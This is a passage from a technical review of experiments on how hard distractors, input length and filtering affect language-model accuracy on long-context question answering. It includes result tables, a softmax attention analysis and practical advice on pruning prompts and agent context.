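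| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, Mazor and colleagues | Length, and roughly the position of the evidence | Number of documents | Fewer documents raised scores by 5% to 10% in most models |
| Repantis and colleagues | Number of passages, and nearly the length | Similarity of 15 of the 19 distractors | Less similar distractors recovered about a quarter of the loss |
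| Luo and colleagues | Number of documents, and roughly the length | Similarity of the distractors | Similar documents cost GPT-5 mini 3 to 4 points more; the other two models showed no consistent gap |
| Gao and colleagues, main test | Length | Share of hard distractors | The first 10% of hard distractors caused a disproportionate part of the loss |
| Gao and colleagues, two filters | Amount of one kind of filler | Amount of the other kind, and so the length | Removing either kind helped about equally until almost no hard distractors remained |
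| Gao and colleagues, proportional reduction | Share of hard distractors | Length, and so the number of hard distractors | Accuracy rose as inputs shrank, whatever the share |
| Arjmandi | Intended size of the cut | Whether the cut kept the evidence | Cutting the middle lowered scores; cutting only filler mostly did not |

### Similar text at a fixed length

Repantis and colleagues gave two small models questions, each with 20 snippets of 50 words, about 1,500 tokens in all. One snippet contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the best matches for the question according to BM25, a ranking method based on shared keywords. In the control, low-ranked snippets from the same collection replaced 15 of those 19. The researchers excluded any other snippet that contained the answer. F1 in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how much the model's words overlap with the right answer.

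| Model and measure | Evidence alone | 19 hard distractors | 4 hard, 15 low-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact answers (%) | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Phi-2, F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact answers (%) | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 |

The swap recovered 23% of the lost F1 in both models. The gain in exact answers was less certain for Qwen, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 9.5 points. The remaining loss may not be due to length, because four hard distractors were still present and the first few may cause most of the harm.

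With 80-word snippets, Qwen's gain in exact answers disappeared. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the text that supports the answer. But there was also little lost accuracy to recover, since the hard distractors had lowered exact answers only from 31.0% to 29.5%. The researchers present the study as a demonstration of a method on one dataset and two small models.

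Luo and colleagues tested newer models with 270 questions about 85 long documents. They added two or four distractors of 10 to 40 pages each, either on the same topic as the source document or chosen at random. The random distractors were on-topic distractors for other questions, so both kinds came from the same pool. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Source alone | 2 similar | 2 random | 4 similar | 4 random |
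|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Adding four random documents tripled the length of the typical input, to roughly 90,000 tokens, but lowered GPT-5 mini's score by only 1.5 points. Using similar documents instead lowered it by another 4.1 points, or 11 questions. Across both sizes, the gap between similar and random documents was statistically significant for this model (p = 0.016).

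The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Luo and colleagues based their main claims on GPT-5 mini because its scores varied most, which made finding an effect more likely. With two distractors, the typical input with similar documents was also 11% longer than its counterpart with random documents, and with four it was 6% longer. The researchers say they cannot fully separate the effect of similarity from that of length, and they call the result directional because they ran each condition only once.

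*UNREAL* (2026) also reports that distractors from a search system lowered scores more than the same number of random ones on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the evidence share few words. The gap grew with the number of passages.

In a slightly different test, Levy, Mazor and colleagues gave models questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which held the evidence. They removed distractor paragraphs in steps, each time lengthening the remaining paragraphs with more text from their Wikipedia pages to keep the total token count the same. Scores improved for the Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models but not for Qwen2, though all of these models are now old.

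This shows that the same number of tokens can do more harm when they come from more documents, but it doesn't show why. With fewer documents, the input covers fewer topics and includes more text from the pages that contain the evidence. When the researchers used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models did better with more documents, possibly because random paragraphs were easier to ignore than extra text about the subject of the evidence.

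### The first drop of ink

Gao and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as hard distractors replace weaker filler in an input of fixed length. They used questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, where most questions need a single fact, and from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts. Each input had one passage with the answer and filler passages of 100 to 150 tokens. For the filler, they mixed hard distractors either with easy filler, which repeated a few sentences such as "The grass is green", or with random Wikipedia passages. They shuffled the passages and tested 200 questions per setting.

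The next table gives accuracy in percent on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with easy filler making up the rest.

| Share of hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 20% | 70.5 | 34.0 | 81.5 |
| 60% | 63.5 | 40.0 | 79.5 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

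The first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the loss in Llama, 63% in Qwen2.5 and 50% in Qwen3. They would have caused only 10% if every hard distractor did equal harm. Gao and colleagues compare this to a drop of ink clouding a glass of water. The effect was weaker for the largest model on two other datasets, where the first 10% caused 32% of the loss on TriviaQA and 22% on PopQA.

An input of this size holds about a thousand passages, so the first 10% is about a hundred hard distractors. The first ten of these lowered Llama's score by only 1.5 points and did not lower Qwen2.5's score.

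### Why the curve bends

Gao and colleagues explain the bend with the softmax. Suppose that the evidence has score $s$, and that the filler has $T$ tokens, of which a share $p$ are hard. A hard token scores $\Delta_h$ below the evidence and an easy token scores $\Delta_e$ below it. The hard tokens then add $pT e^{s-\Delta_h}$ to the denominator of the softmax, and the easy tokens add $(1-p)T e^{s-\Delta_e}$. Dividing everything by $e^s$ gives the attention on the evidence:

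$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)a + pb + c}, \qquad a = Te^{-\Delta_e}, \quad b = Te^{-\Delta_h}$$

Here $c$ covers the question and the instructions. With $D = 1 + a + c + p(b-a)$ for the denominator, the first and second derivatives are

$$\alpha'(p) = -\frac{b-a}{D^2}, \qquad \alpha''(p) = \frac{2(b-a)^2}{D^3}$$

Hard tokens have scores closer to the evidence's score than easy tokens do, so $b$ is larger than $a$. This makes the first derivative negative and the second positive, which means attention on the evidence falls as $p$ grows, but more and more slowly. When $a$ and $b$ are large, the shape of the curve depends only on the ratio $b/a = e^{\Delta_e - \Delta_h}$, which is the number of easy tokens that together have the same weight as one hard token.

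To estimate that ratio, the researchers measured scores in the 1% to 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads that do most to retrieve evidence. Easy tokens scored about 7 to 10 below the evidence, and hard tokens about 2 to 3 below. The gap between hard and easy tokens averaged 5.83, so one hard token counts as much as about 340 easy ones ($e^{5.83}$). The gap was 8.0 when 1% of the filler was hard and 4.1 when 90% was, so the first hard distractors do even more harm than they would if the ratio were constant.

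The formula treats the evidence as a single token. For a passage of 125 tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$ should each be divided by 125, which raises the curve but leaves it convex. With that correction, and ignoring $c$, a prompt with 128,000 filler tokens and margins of 8.5 and 2.67 gives the evidence 83% of the attention when no filler is hard, 52% when 1% is hard, 12% at 10% and 1.4% at 100%. Llama's accuracy barely changed between no hard filler and 1%, which fits Liu's finding that a model can lose a good deal of attention on the evidence before it starts to fail. The formula explains why the accuracy curve flattens, but it does not predict accuracy directly.

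Sharpening the softmax did not help either. Dividing every score by 0.9 widens the evidence's lead over each distractor by 11%, but it lowered Llama's accuracy at every share of hard distractors. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having been trained without this scaling.

### Removing hard text or random text

In practice a filter deletes passages instead of replacing them, so Gao and colleagues compared two filters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Filter Hard started with 131,000 tokens, 80% of them hard distractors and 20% random passages, and removed only hard distractors. Filter Random started with the reverse mixture and removed only random passages. As the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount with both filters. Filter Hard did clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when it had almost no hard distractors left. Gao and colleagues conclude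 that most of the gain from ordinary filtering comes from the shorter input.

This result is surprising given their own ratio. If a random token counts as 1 and a hard token as 340, the total competition with the evidence is as follows.

| Filter | 131,000 tokens | 47,000 tokens | 27,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter Hard | 35.7 million | 7.1 million | 0.3 million |
| Filter Random | 9.0 million | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |

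When the input is shortened to 47,000 tokens, Filter Hard reduces competition for attention fivefold, while Filter Random reduces it by about 1%. If this competition were the only cause of errors, Filter Random should have produced almost no improvement.

One explanation is that length itself, or the distance between the evidence and the question, causes errors. The evidence is at a random position, on average half the input's length from the end, so both filters shorten that distance by removing text. The longest inputs also filled Llama's entire context window, and Veseli and colleagues found that models use early text least well when the window is full.

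Another explanation is that the ratio of 340 does not apply here, because Gao and colleagues measured it against the repeated easy sentences. The filters used random Wikipedia passages, which probably score closer to the evidence. If a hard token competed only as much as three random tokens, Filter Random would cut the competition by 46% and Filter Hard by 74%. If hard and random tokens competed equally, both filters would cut it by 64%.

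The paper's detailed results show how much harm random passages do by themselves. The table gives percent accuracy for inputs with only one kind of filler.

| Model and questions | 4,000 tokens, easy | 128,000, easy | 128,000, random | 128,000, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 89.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 86.5 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 84.5 | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
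| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 75.5 | 68.5 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 93.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 88.5 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

On HotpotQA, random passages did almost as much harm as hard ones in all three models, so a 340-to-1 weighting between the two cannot be right for that dataset. Random passages also caused most of Qwen2.5's loss on Natural Questions. But they did Llama little harm there, so the mismatch in the ratio is unlikely to explain all of Llama's gain from Filter Random.

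### Proportional reduction and a larger model

Gao and colleagues also shrank inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of hard distractors in the filler at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the inputs shrank, and the curves for the three shares largely overlapped. They describe this as the pure effect of length. But when the share is constant, shorter inputs also contain fewer hard distractors. At the 50% share, hard distractors drop from about 65,500 tokens to 13,500. If the harm depends on the number of hard distractors, less distraction would produce the same rise in accuracy.

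The overlap contains some evidence that length itself hurts performance. An input of 131,000 tokens with 20% hard distractors has about as much hard distractor text as one of 33,000 tokens with 80%, but performance was better on the shorter input.

Gao and colleagues left Qwen3-Next-80B out of their filtering tests, but the detailed results allow the same comparison for it. These results cover every mixture at several lengths, so they include pairs of inputs that differ by 96,000 tokens of one kind of filler but each contain about 25,600 tokens of the other. The next table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when the input shortens from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, averaged over the four question sets.

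| Model | Easy filler removed, hard kept | Random passages removed, hard kept | Hard distractors removed, random kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 | 23.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.0 | 1.4 | 9.9 |

Removing easy filler barely changes the competition for attention, yet it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by almost 19 points, which is good evidence that length or distance harms that model. Shortening the input brings most of Qwen2.5's gain, as Gao and colleagues conclude, but it barely helps the 80-billion-parameter model, which clearly benefits only from removing hard distractors. Each average covers 800 questions, so a gain of 1 or 2 points could be chance, but the difference between 1.4 and 9.9 points is unlikely to be.

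Without hard distractors, increasing easy filler from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered average accuracy by 5.9 points in Llama and 9.6 in Qwen2.5, but left it unchanged in Qwen3. Liu had found visible neutral filler harmless at 32,000 tokens in one small model. The Qwen3 result extends that finding to a longer input and a much larger model, although the easy filler was extremely repetitive. The Llama and Qwen2.5 results show that the finding does not hold for every model.

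### Cuts that remove the evidence

All of these experiments kept the evidence in the input, but a real filter may delete it. Arjmandi showed how much this matters by cutting inputs to a quarter of their length in two ways, dropping the middle or dropping only unneeded filler. The models were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude, all since superseded.

Besides BABILong, the tests included GraphWalks, in which the model must find every node within a certain number of steps in a long list of connections, and MRCR v2, in which it must retrieve one response from a long conversation. The table gives the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

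| Model | BABILong, middle cut | BABILong, filler cut | GraphWalks, middle cut | GraphWalks, filler cut | MRCR v2, middle cut | MRCR v2, filler cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.138 | +0.083 | −0.352 | +0.083 | −0.088 | +0.198 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −0.175 | +0.104 | −0.427 | 0.000 | −0.655 | −0.112 |
| Opus 4.7 | −0.433 | +0.008 | −0.407 | −0.041 | −0.565 | −0.060 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.613 | +0.017 | −0.397 | +0.040 | not tested | not tested |

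Cutting the middle of BABILong inputs lowered Haiku's and Sonnet's scores, while cutting only filler raised them, so the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about whether shorter inputs help. The gains for these two models were the only statistically significant ones. Cutting the middle left the necessary material intact in only 26% of the GraphWalks and MRCR v2 inputs. Stronger models lost more on BABILong because they started with more right answers. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 0.921 to 0.308.

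The two methods did not always shorten the input equally. A quarter of the BABILong inputs had no filler, so the second method removed nothing from them, while the first still deleted facts.

Arjmandi suggests that Opus and GPT-5.5 gained nothing on BABILong because they were already at their ceiling. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, but Opus scored only about 0.72. On questions that needed two facts, Opus scored 0.90 without filler, 0.40 with 32,000 tokens of text and 0.35 after most of the filler was removed. Those scores come from only 20 questions each, but they agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that partial filtering may achieve little.

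Even careful removal of text can take out something useful. On MRCR v2, Sonnet's score fell significantly after text was removed, although every copy of the request and its response remained. Arjmandi attributes the drop to the loss of the surrounding conversation.

### Deciding what to cut

Removing text risks deleting evidence, and this risk matters more for stronger models. On BABILong, GPT-5.5 gained 0.017 when the cut removed only filler and lost 0.613 when the cut nearly always damaged the evidence. At those rates, a filter would do more harm than good if it destroyed the evidence in more than about 3% of inputs. The limit would be about 38% for Haiku 4.5, which gained more from removing filler and lost less when evidence was damaged.

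Text that contradicts the evidence is the best candidate for removal. Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving conflicts before shortening anything. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) tested a related idea by deleting parts of the earlier reasoning of agents that work with images. When that reasoning conflicted with later evidence, selective deletion raised accuracy by 27 points, and random deletion helped less. Shortening alone does not explain the benefit, because over three broader tests, deleting a random third of the reasoning lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 42.0%, while selectively deleting 58% raised it to 50.3%.

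Hard distractors are the next thing to remove, but removing some of them may not be enough. In the Natural Questions test at 128,000 tokens, replacing 90% of the hard distractors with easy filler recovered at most half of the loss in any of the three models. Gao and colleagues therefore advise retrieving fewer doubtful passages in the first place. However, a stricter search is more likely to miss the evidence. A better ranking method would ease this trade-off, but a shorter list from the same method would not.

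Whether to cut neutral text depends on the model and the task. A small model with a nearly full context window may improve when any text is removed. A larger model may gain nothing on questions of fact, but it may still benefit on hard reasoning, since a passage of Shakespeare lowered even large models' accuracy on difficult math. Copying the relevant passages into a new prompt, as Du and colleagues did, reduces length, distance and distraction together, so you can use it without knowing which one caused the errors.

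For agents, deleting padding often changes accuracy very little. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) removed restated and padded reasoning while agents worked. On a software test, deleting 41% of the reasoning left the success rate at about 89%. On a test of tool use, deleting 46% lowered the success rate from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deletion does not always save money. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) cites a measurement by Weinberger and Hozez in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool outputs coincided with a 6.8% higher bill. An agent may have to fetch deleted material again, and changing the earlier part of a prompt can prevent the provider from reusing work it has already done.
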